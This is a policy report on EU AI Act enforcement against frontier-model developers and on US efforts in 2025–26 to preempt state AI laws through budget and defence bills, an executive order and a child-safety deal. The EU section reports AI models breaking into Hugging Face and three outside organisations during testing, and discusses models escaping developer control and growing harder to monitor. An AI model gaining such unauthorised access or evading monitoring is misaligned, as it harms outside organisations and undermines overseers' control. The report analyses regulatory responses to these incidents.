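In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's high-risk rules and its duties on models for two years. The Commission refused within days, and the model duties began on schedule in August.

That refusal cannot explain why the omnibus spared the model duties, because the Commission had also refused to delay the high-risk rules. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, still wanted to keep the original timetable, while the Commission was considering a stop-the-clock measure. Two months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

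The most convincing explanation is that the reasons for that delay, missing standards and missing national authorities, did not apply to models. Model developers had the Code of Practice in place of standards, and their single supervisor already existed.

The frontier-model duties already applied, which also helped protect them. Developers had written their documentation and set up their procedures, so a delay would have saved them less than it saved companies that had not yet started. But being in force did not guarantee protection, because the omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty, which had applied for even longer. Legislators could also have kept the frontier-model duties and postponed the Commission's enforcement powers, which had not yet started.

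The small number of European companies affected probably mattered too. Of the five signatories Christoph names, only Mistral is European. But this can explain the outcome only if the Commission was also willing to resist American pressure, since it might have offered weaker duties as a concession in trade talks.

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 came too late to influence how the omnibus treated the duties. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, but Parliament and the Council had already voted on the omnibus. Concern about AI-assisted hacking raised by Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring may have had some influence. Piotr Müller, whose conservative group wanted the omnibus to go further, asked at the time whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The Commission's proposal had left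 the duties intact months before, so Mythos could at most have discouraged legislators from adding cuts later. The enacted text cannot show whether any legislators tried and failed to weaken or strengthen the duties.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for reports from companies that build on a model, and for whistleblowers.

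Virkkunen confirmed the requests to a news outlet that week without naming the companies. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. They had either failed to publish a summary of their training data or ignored informal enquiries.

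Some developers of advanced models did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This fits the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The AI Office uses its formal powers when those talks are not enough.

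That seems to be what happened with OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. They discussed models that escape their developers' control, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission.

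*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for Article 55 because a developer that cannot follow what its model is doing will struggle to assess the risks or report an incident promptly.

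By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the act cover a test that goes wrong?

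The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the act therefore does not cover testing, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the incidents as a test of whether the act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

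The exemption covers only activity before release, so the duties in Article 55 would probably apply if a developer was testing a model it already sold in the EU. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as the trial of a system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, even if the agent breaks into another company's servers.

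The people who spoke to Bloomberg also described an argument that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the developer broke the law by failing to foresee and limit the danger, whatever the legal status of the test itself. The argument is fairly strong for a developer with similar models on the market, because it must keep assessing the risks of those models and an escape is relevant evidence. It is weaker for an entirely new model. Signatories to the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, but a voluntary code cannot extend a law to activity that the law exempts.

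Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model in March, and it escapes and copies patient records from a German hospital. If the developer releases the model in the EU in June, the AI Office can ask how its risk assessment accounted for the escape, and can penalise a poor answer. If the developer never releases the model, it may never owe the AI Office an explanation under Article 55, and the hospital would have to rely on data-protection and computer-crime law. The AI Act would then be weakest for a model that its developer considered too dangerous to sell but kept using internally.

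Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act. This suggests that OpenAI did not want to rely on the exemption, although it may have reported the incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

Legislators could have clarified the exemption in the omnibus, which amended other parts of the same article, but they left it unchanged. They finished voting before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so they probably did not have incidents like this in mind. California's SB 53, by contrast, explicitly covers risks from models that large developers use internally.

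### Staff and pace

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a Swiss-founded policy group, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the safety unit is a fair measure of current capacity, it would have to grow almost fourfold to reach 160.

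The omnibus adds to the AI Office's work by giving it sole responsibility for many popular AI products. To address this, legislators call in recital 29 for enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise", and a new paragraph in Article 64 requires adequate resources for enforcement. Both provisions leave the EU's budget procedure unaffected, and neither specifies staff numbers or funding. The AI Office can recover its costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but it first needs staff to investigate them.

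Critics also want the AI Office to act faster. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the original AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a corporate blog post". Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and two other policy groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Two members of Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were among those who joined.

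The complaint that the AI Office is moving too slowly seems premature. Christoph compares the office with the team that enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against large online platforms. That team opened its first proceedings, against X, within months of the rules taking effect, and imposed no fines in the first year. If the Commission opens its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by January, it will have moved at about the same pace with a smaller, less experienced team. A rushed case that failed in court on the research exemption could also weaken the AI Office.

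The letter makes a better point about evidence. The strictest duties depend largely on what developers report about their own models, such as the computing they used and their evaluation results. Forty specialists can read those reports and ask further questions, but checking them requires access to the models and the means to repeat difficult tests. The AI Office has had the legal right to carry out such checks since August. The Commission has made its requests for information public but has not yet announced an evaluation of its own.

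## The US attempts of 2025 to block state AI laws through the budget and defence bills

By 2025 Congress had placed no general safety duties on AI developers, so a federal package could weaken such duties only by overriding the states. Republican leaders tried this twice that year. They first put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. They then tried to attach similar language to the defence bill and failed again. In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use lawsuits and grant money against state AI laws.

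### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House passed the budget bill in May 2025. One clause barred states and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, such as software that screens tenants or job applicants. The clause exempted generally applicable laws, such as a fraud statute that applies whether or not the scammer uses AI. It created no federal duties to replace the state ones.

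A plain ban was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule, which lets senators remove provisions extraneous to the budget. According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, this led Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, to turn the ban into a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet connections. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz later narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. On 27 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that a narrower version could stay in the bill, according to News From The States. Sponsors of a future budget bill could therefore try the same design.

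| Version | Length | States affected | Laws exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May | Ten years | All | Generally applicable laws |
| Senate, early June | Ten years | Those wanting BEAD money | Generally applicable laws |
| Senate, late June | Ten years | Those wanting part of the new $500 million | Generally applicable laws |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, 29 June | Five years | Those wanting part of the new $500 million | Generally applicable laws, including those on child safety and likenesses, if they pass a burden test |

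Turning the ban into a funding condition let states keep their AI laws by declining the money. BEAD covers 56 states and territories, so an even split of $500 million would have given each about $9 million, compared with an average of about $758 million from the original programme. A state that valued its AI laws could easily have gone without the smaller sum.

Opponents doubted that states would lose so little money by refusing the moratorium. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the revised text still put the whole $42.45 billion at risk, because no state had yet received its money and the federal agency running the programme could press states to accept the moratorium. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, read the final drafts as putting a state's original BEAD funds at risk only if it took a share of the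 new money. If Bullock is right, California could have refused the $9 million and regulated as it liked. The changes that got the moratorium past the Byrd rule would then have made it much weaker against the states most likely to regulate frontier developers.

Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws that remained in force after the vote. The moratorium had threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation, and Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which was enacted but not yet in effect. For frontier safety, the moratorium mattered mainly because it would have blocked future duties, since neither of the main frontier laws had been enacted when the Senate voted. New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act, and California enacted SB 53, which requires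 large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, 90 days after the vote. Under the House text, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

### The deal between Cruz and Blackburn

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium because it would affect laws such as the ELVIS Act and state laws against child sexual abuse material. On Sunday 29 June she announced a deal with Cruz. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* describes it as a five-year "temporary pause" for states that wanted part of the $500 million. The deal exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice.

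Under the exemptions, states could enforce such laws against AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", as quoted in Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Arnold and Bullock explained in *The AI Moratorium* (2025), published that evening, how this condition could undo the exemptions. The drafters had listed child-safety and likeness laws as examples of generally applicable laws and put the burden test after a comma at the end of the list, so a court would probably apply the test to every law on it. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden, and a court could easily call that disproportionate.

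The more precisely a state law targeted a harm caused by AI, the less likely it was to qualify for exemption. Suppose a state has two laws on sexual images of children. One makes it a crime to produce them by any means, so it burdens AI companies no more than photographers. The other requires companies that offer image generators to test whether their systems can produce such images, and to block those images. Only AI companies pay to comply with the second law, so they could argue that its burden is disproportionate.

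In one respect the deal was worse for the states than the text it replaced, because it added a burden test to the exemption for generally applicable laws. Arnold and Bullock warned that facial-recognition and data-protection laws might lose their exemption. They also expected that companies could sue to block enforcement. Even if a state won, a three-year case would have used up most of the five-year pause.

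The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that the deal merely named some of the general laws already exempt, a category that also includes civil rights law and product recalls. A court might have agreed, because the text tied the test to what a law needed to "reasonably effectuate" its purposes, and a judge could have decided that the burden of protecting children was never undue. But the drafters wrote "undue or disproportionate", so a company could have argued that a law fails if its burden is either. A senator who wanted to protect the ELVIS Act could have removed the doubt by exempting it by name.

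### Why the Senate struck it out

The people the exemptions were meant to satisfy rejected them within a day. *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, collects their statements. Songwriters of North America objected that the deal would still weaken protections for creators. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had drafted the deal without its input. A coalition of more than 130 organisations pointed out that many child-safety laws burden AI systems "by design". On the right, Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

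Many state Republicans opposed the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the Senate against it, and Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers also opposed it.

Blackburn's office then confirmed to Axios (2025) that the deal was off. According to The Washington Times (2025), Blackburn argued in the Senate that states were the ones protecting children and content creators online. She joined Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment whose only instruction, according to the U.S. Senate filing, was to "strike section 40012."

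Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), a page of congressional data, records that the Senate agreed to the amendment on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 (record vote 363). Cruz voted to strike his own proposal, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment. The Senate struck the ten-year version because it had never adopted the five-year compromise. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the Senate then passed the budget bill by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and that Trump signed it on 4 July.

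The 99 votes to strike the moratorium exaggerate how many senators opposed preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every member of the Democratic caucus voted to strike, only four Republicans had to join them. Once the deal collapsed, Republicans who had been willing to accept the moratorium had little reason to defend an unpopular clause that was about to lose. Cruz continued to support preemption after voting against his own text. The vote is better evidence that the moratorium was a political liability than that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

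The Senate's rules also helped the opponents. During a budget debate, senators can force separate votes on individual provisions, and here they voted on amendments for 27 hours. This let them remove the moratorium and still pass the tax cuts. Members of the European Parliament cannot remove one clause from a trilogue deal so easily.

### The limits of a carve-out

The deal is unusually direct evidence that an exemption was written to win votes. Arnold and Bullock judged that its drafters wrote it specifically to address Blackburn's concerns, and it won her support for about a day.

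An exemption gives legislators less reason to support a deregulatory package than a new ban attached to it, because an exemption offers them nothing new. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images gave members of Parliament a prohibition that the old AI Act did not provide. The exemptions offered Blackburn only the survival of laws that states already had. That is worth something to a senator who expects the moratorium to pass, but a senator who can defeat it keeps the same laws without any burden test. The exemptions therefore lost value as the moratorium's defeat became more likely.

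Such exemptions are also hard to draft, because if they cover all child-safety laws, state legislatures can relabel other laws to qualify. A state could, for example, require developers to test every chatbot for harm to minors, and the tests would also reveal a good deal about the chatbot's other dangers. Bullock similarly argues that modest amendments might turn many of the laws the White House most dislikes into child-safety laws. Cruz's burden test guarded against this, but it also lost him the support the exemptions were meant to win.

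None of the exemptions mentioned catastrophic risk. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and the moratorium had survived, states that took the money would have had some chance of defending their child-safety laws but almost none of defending a law like SB 53. Frontier safety is at risk whenever a majority depends on carve-outs, because negotiators exempt the harms that voters already recognise, and few voters in 2025 were asking for safety frameworks.

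### The defence bill

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were looking to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill, the NDAA. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Trump endorsed the idea the next day: "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the proposal a "poison pill".

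The leaders had not released a text by then. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that no real argument connected the plan with defence. He also noted that neither Speaker Mike Johnson nor the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had done much to promote it. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the right place for the measure, and the final bill did not contain it.

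The attempt probably failed because legislators feel bound to pass the defence bill, which makes them reluctant to attach a rider as divisive as preemption. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so its managers needed Democrats, and after the 99–1 vote they could not count on every Republican either. They lost nothing by leaving preemption out, whereas keeping it might have delayed military pay and procurement. Preemption's supporters also had only a few weeks, no agreed federal standard to offer in exchange, and no published text to show child-safety groups that this version was any better than the last.

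### What the executive order can and cannot do

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025, while the defence bill was still going through Congress. He told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold grants and look for existing federal powers that might override those laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill. Bullock stresses that the order itself does not preempt any state law, because a president generally cannot do that without Congress.

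That draft bill was not to override state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the bill, so government lawyers could still sue over a child-safety law, and agencies could still withhold money because of one.

#### Lawsuits

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). Trump suggested that it argue, among other things, that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. Bullock thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed against the frontier laws. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law is generally unconstitutional on this ground only if it deliberately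 favours the state's own businesses. SB 53 hardly does that, since many of the largest developers it binds are Californian.

The technology investor Andreessen Horowitz has relied on an older test, from a 1970 case about cantaloupes, under which courts strike down a state law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm argued that New York's RAISE Act was unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock replies, convincingly, that this is a disagreement about policy, which courts usually leave to elected legislatures.

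The Justice Department's best-known case rested on a different argument. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over its algorithmic discrimination law. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department joined the suit with its own complaint, which alleged that the law compelled discrimination and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature has since repealed the disputed provision.

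In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI nudification tools, and a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A month earlier, the EU had added a similar ban to its AI omnibus. The department's filing suggests that a popular aim won't necessarily protect a state law from a federal challenge.

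As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A leaked draft of the order had criticised SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculative, but the White House removed both passages before Trump signed it. Bullock thought the removal made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53. S&P Global reported in March that two Republican members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, had written a letter urging the administration to target the RAISE Act as well, because it made New York a "de facto national regulator". The department may have held back because the legal arguments are weak. It may also be hard to present SB 53 as a serious burden when large developers already publish the kind of safety frameworks it requires.

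#### Money

Bullock considers the funding threat the part of the order most likely to change state policy. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, to bar states that have them from the roughly $21 billion in BEAD money left after broadband networks are built. He also told agencies to consider similar conditions on their other discretionary grants.

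It is uncertain whether the government can lawfully withhold BEAD money from states because of their AI laws. Congress set a formula for distributing the money and did not mention AI laws. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on states' help with immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had not authorised such a condition. But decisions by the agency that runs BEAD are unusually hard to challenge, because the statute generally lets courts overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, and even a state that won might wait years for its money.

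California and New York can afford to lose some broadband funds, but smaller, rural and often Republican states may not be able to. The threat of losing these funds is therefore better suited to discouraging new laws in those states than to undoing the two main frontier laws.

The department missed its March deadline for the notice setting out the funding condition. It had still not released the notice by late September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Separate guidance on how states could spend the leftover money was also late, which held up funds for states that had no AI laws. The senators demanding the guidance included the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy.

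#### Other federal powers

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed the policy statement Trump had requested, with comments due by 31 July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes a plan to pursue AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers. It traces the proposal to Trump's instruction to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Stateline notes that Colorado had by then repealed the provision Trump had used as his example. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law, though companies may cite it in court.

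The order threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act most directly by instructing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The commission regulates telecommunications, and Bullock finds that specialists almost universally agree its governing statute gives it no authority over AI. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The commission's deadline also depended on the Commerce Department first publishing its list of onerous laws.

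The order may have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills, though nobody can count how many, but it has not stopped the states from preparing to enforce the laws they have. In November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Dille (2026) reported that month, in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, that the department had created a separate task force to coordinate its own civil and criminal cases involving AI.

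### One national rule or fifty

The case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models, because a developer generally sells the same model in every state. If ten states define a safety incident in ten ways, the developer's staff have to check each event against ten definitions while they are still trying to contain it, which adds paperwork without making anyone safer. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. State laws also face a democratic objection, because a developer that changes its model to comply with California law usually changes it for people in Ohio, who had no vote on that law. The risks that frontier laws address, such as help with biological weapons, concern national security, where the federal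 government has intelligence and expertise that states lack.

In the order, Trump added that 50 different state regimes are hardest on start-ups and could make the United States lose its lead in AI. The point about start-ups is reasonable for laws on hiring or consumer software, which can bind small firms in every state where they have customers. It is much weaker for SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to large developers.

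State leaders reply that they legislate because Congress has not, and that their laws let the country see which duties work before it adopts them nationally. They also doubt that the patchwork is as bad as critics say. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but S&P Global counts 145 enacted that year, and most of those had nothing to do with frontier models. Republican states regulate AI too. Texas, Cruz's home state, enacted an AI law less than three weeks after his office promised to stop states "from strangling AI deployment".

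Both sides could accept a federal law with duties at least as strict as California's. Developers would have one set of rules, and the states would lose little protection, though they would give up the power to respond to new dangers faster than Congress. California's SB 53 already lets developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard. The 2025 proposals did not include such a law. The moratorium would have suspended state duties for five or ten years without putting federal duties in their place, so the good arguments for a national rule did little to support it.

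## The 2026 White House offer: child-safety laws in return for overriding state AI laws

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a deal in which it would support the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and federal age verification if Congress agreed to override some state AI laws. The deal offered Senator Marsha Blackburn new federal laws, including one she had long promoted, whereas the failed 2025 deal had offered her only exemptions for existing state laws. The package never reached a vote, while both chambers made progress on child-safety bills that did not override state AI laws.

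### From recommendations to an offer

By March 2026, supporters of preemption had twice failed to attach it to unrelated bills. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the administration and House Republican leaders now wanted to add it to a package of children's online safety bills, which they hoped would attract bipartisan support.

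Three days later, on 20 March, the White House published recommendations for a national AI law. According to IAPP's *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*, parents would get tools to manage privacy settings and screen time, and AI platforms would have to establish users' ages, for example by asking a parent to confirm them. The recommendations also called for preempting state AI laws. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* reports that the administration wanted Congress to act by the end of the year and that Blackburn released her own 291-page draft at the same time. Her draft included KOSA. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* describes combining AI rules with child safety as a way to build broader support.

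The June offer made this combination an explicit exchange. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 June that the White House was negotiating preemption of some state AI laws in return for backing Congress's technology bills. Blackburn's spokesperson confirmed that Blackburn was leading the talks, named the three measures, and said the package would not be "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety."

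Administration officials briefed conservative family groups and a sexual-violence charity, but a White House official then told the Daily Signal that the meeting was preliminary and that the White House had no position on the proposals discussed (Mitchell, *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, 2026). On 20 July Donald Trump met Blackburn and Ted Cruz in the Oval Office but did not endorse her package. Politico reported that Cruz doubted the package's chances in the Senate, but Punchbowl News later reported that he would support it (Duball, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, 2026).

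The length of the proposed preemption is also unclear. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, puts it at three years, but the Axios report gives that period for a separate House bill on frontier AI by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The discrepancy may come from confusing the two proposals.

### The three measures and the votes they could bring

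Under the Senate's version of KOSA, social media, gaming, messaging and video platforms would owe minors a duty of care, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. They would also have to turn on protective settings for minors by default. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but it did not pass the House.

The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. A singer could sue someone who released a song in an unauthorised AI copy of her voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act already protects people there, so Blackburn could present the bill as extending her state's policy nationwide.

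Age verification could refer to several bills. Mitchell reported that the package would include the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages and involve parents in children's downloads. Family groups also wanted the SCREEN Act, which would require age checks on pornography sites, and the GUARD Act, which would protect minors from chatbots.

Nobody appears to have published a count of votes for the package, so the table shows only whom each part could attract or alienate.

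| Part of the package | Could attract | Could alienate |
|---|---|---|
| KOSA | Blackburn; Democratic supporters such as Richard Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell | House Republicans who prefer parental controls to a duty of care; free-speech advocates |
| NO FAKES Act | Blackburn; members close to musicians and other performers | Free-speech advocates |
| Age verification | Social conservatives; Democrats reluctant to oppose a popular measure | Members worried about privacy, including some Democrats |
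| Preemption of state AI laws | Republican leaders and technology companies | Republicans protective of the states; child-safety groups; many Democrats |

Blackburn's support mattered because she had blocked the 2025 moratorium. She also had personal reasons to want a deal. She was running for governor of Tennessee, and as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, a legislative victory and Trump's endorsement would both have helped her campaign.

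One of Mitchell's sources openly explained how a popular clause might make a package harder to oppose. In a poll commissioned by the American Principles Project, a conservative group, 81% of Americans supported age checks for pornography and 83% supported them for app stores. Democrats who voted against a package containing the SCREEN Act would therefore risk taking an unpopular position. But the poll measured support only for age checks. A Democrat could have said that he favoured the checks and opposed the preemption, especially if a separate bill let him vote for the checks.

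Winning over Meta could drive away other supporters of the package. The company reportedly dropped its opposition because it liked the idea of preempting state AI laws and because the app-store bill might shift some responsibility for children's safety to Apple and Google. That probably reduced the lobbying against KOSA, but it also alarmed an advocate who had worked on the bill and suspected that any version acceptable to Meta would be too weak.

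### Objections to the trade

#### Child-safety advocates and the states

The package could have overridden some state child-safety laws as well as state AI laws. Blackburn said its preemption would cover only matters related to her child-safety bills. But according to Mitchell's sources, White House staff described to the advocacy groups a much wider version that would override all state protections on social media, including age-verification and parental-consent rules, as well as state versions of the GUARD Act.

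Suppose a state requires a parent's consent before a 15-year-old can open a social media account. If the wider version passed and the new federal child-safety law had no such requirement, parents in that state would lose the right to refuse consent. The trade could therefore reduce overall protection for families in states with strict rules, although the federal duty of care would be a clear gain in states with no rules.

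Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that preemption should reach no further than the federal protections that come with it. Supporters of a national standard can accept much the same principle. Joel Thayer, in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026), calls preemption a bargain in which broader preemption requires broader federal protections. Thayer's best argument is that Congress can ask states to give up a duty if it is prepared to replace that duty with a federal one. By that standard, a federal duty of care for social media could justify overriding weaker state social media rules, but not California's rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

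The White House was divided over how much state AI law to preempt, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wanted an AI law but warned that many senators were concerned about "not trampling state's rights". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the March recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

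#### Free-speech groups

Other critics thought that overriding state AI laws was not worth accepting the child-safety laws. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) described the deal as trading free expression online for free markets, but accepted that the administration had reason to want relief from burdensome state AI rules. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute later objected that KOSA would let the government define lawful speech as dangerous to minors and make platforms protect minors from it.

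KOSA's supporters reply that the duty concerns how companies design their products. Cantwell argued that platforms should answer for design choices that expose children to harmful material. This reply is convincing for features such as endless scrolling, which a company can change without removing anyone's posts, but less convincing for recommendations. A platform worried about liability for eating disorders may stop recommending any posts on the subject, including those by people describing their recovery.

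Age checks raise a separate problem because sites usually have to collect information about adults to identify children. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports warnings from some Democrats and privacy advocates that this could create new identity and surveillance risks. The White House's March proposal partly addressed these risks by allowing a parent to confirm a child's age without an identity document, though a child could pretend to be the parent.

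### The House passes a package of its own

While the White House was negotiating with Blackburn, the House of Representatives was pursuing its own child-safety legislation. Its Energy and Commerce Committee had combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it in March, 28 to 24, on party lines (The Washington Times, 2026). Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the time that the bills would leave children less safe.

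In June, Pallone and the Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, agreed on a compromise. Its main changes, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), were to add privacy protections for minors, create a federal register of data brokers, and allow states to have laws stricter than the federal one. On 29 June the House passed the revised bill by 267 votes to 117, under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill received 11 votes more than it needed.

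The compromise did not preempt state AI laws (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Pallone called it "a floor, not the ceiling" on children's safety and said that states could still impose a duty of care. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited the same feature as a reason to consider the bill a good first step (Politico, *Kids safety package wins House approval*).

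A bipartisan coalition of 44 state attorneys general still warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited their concerns when she voted against it. The bill's effect would depend largely on which state rules courts considered stricter. For example, if the federal law required parental controls over disappearing messages and a state banned such messages for minors, the state could call its ban stricter, but a company might argue that the ban conflicted with the choice Congress had given parents.

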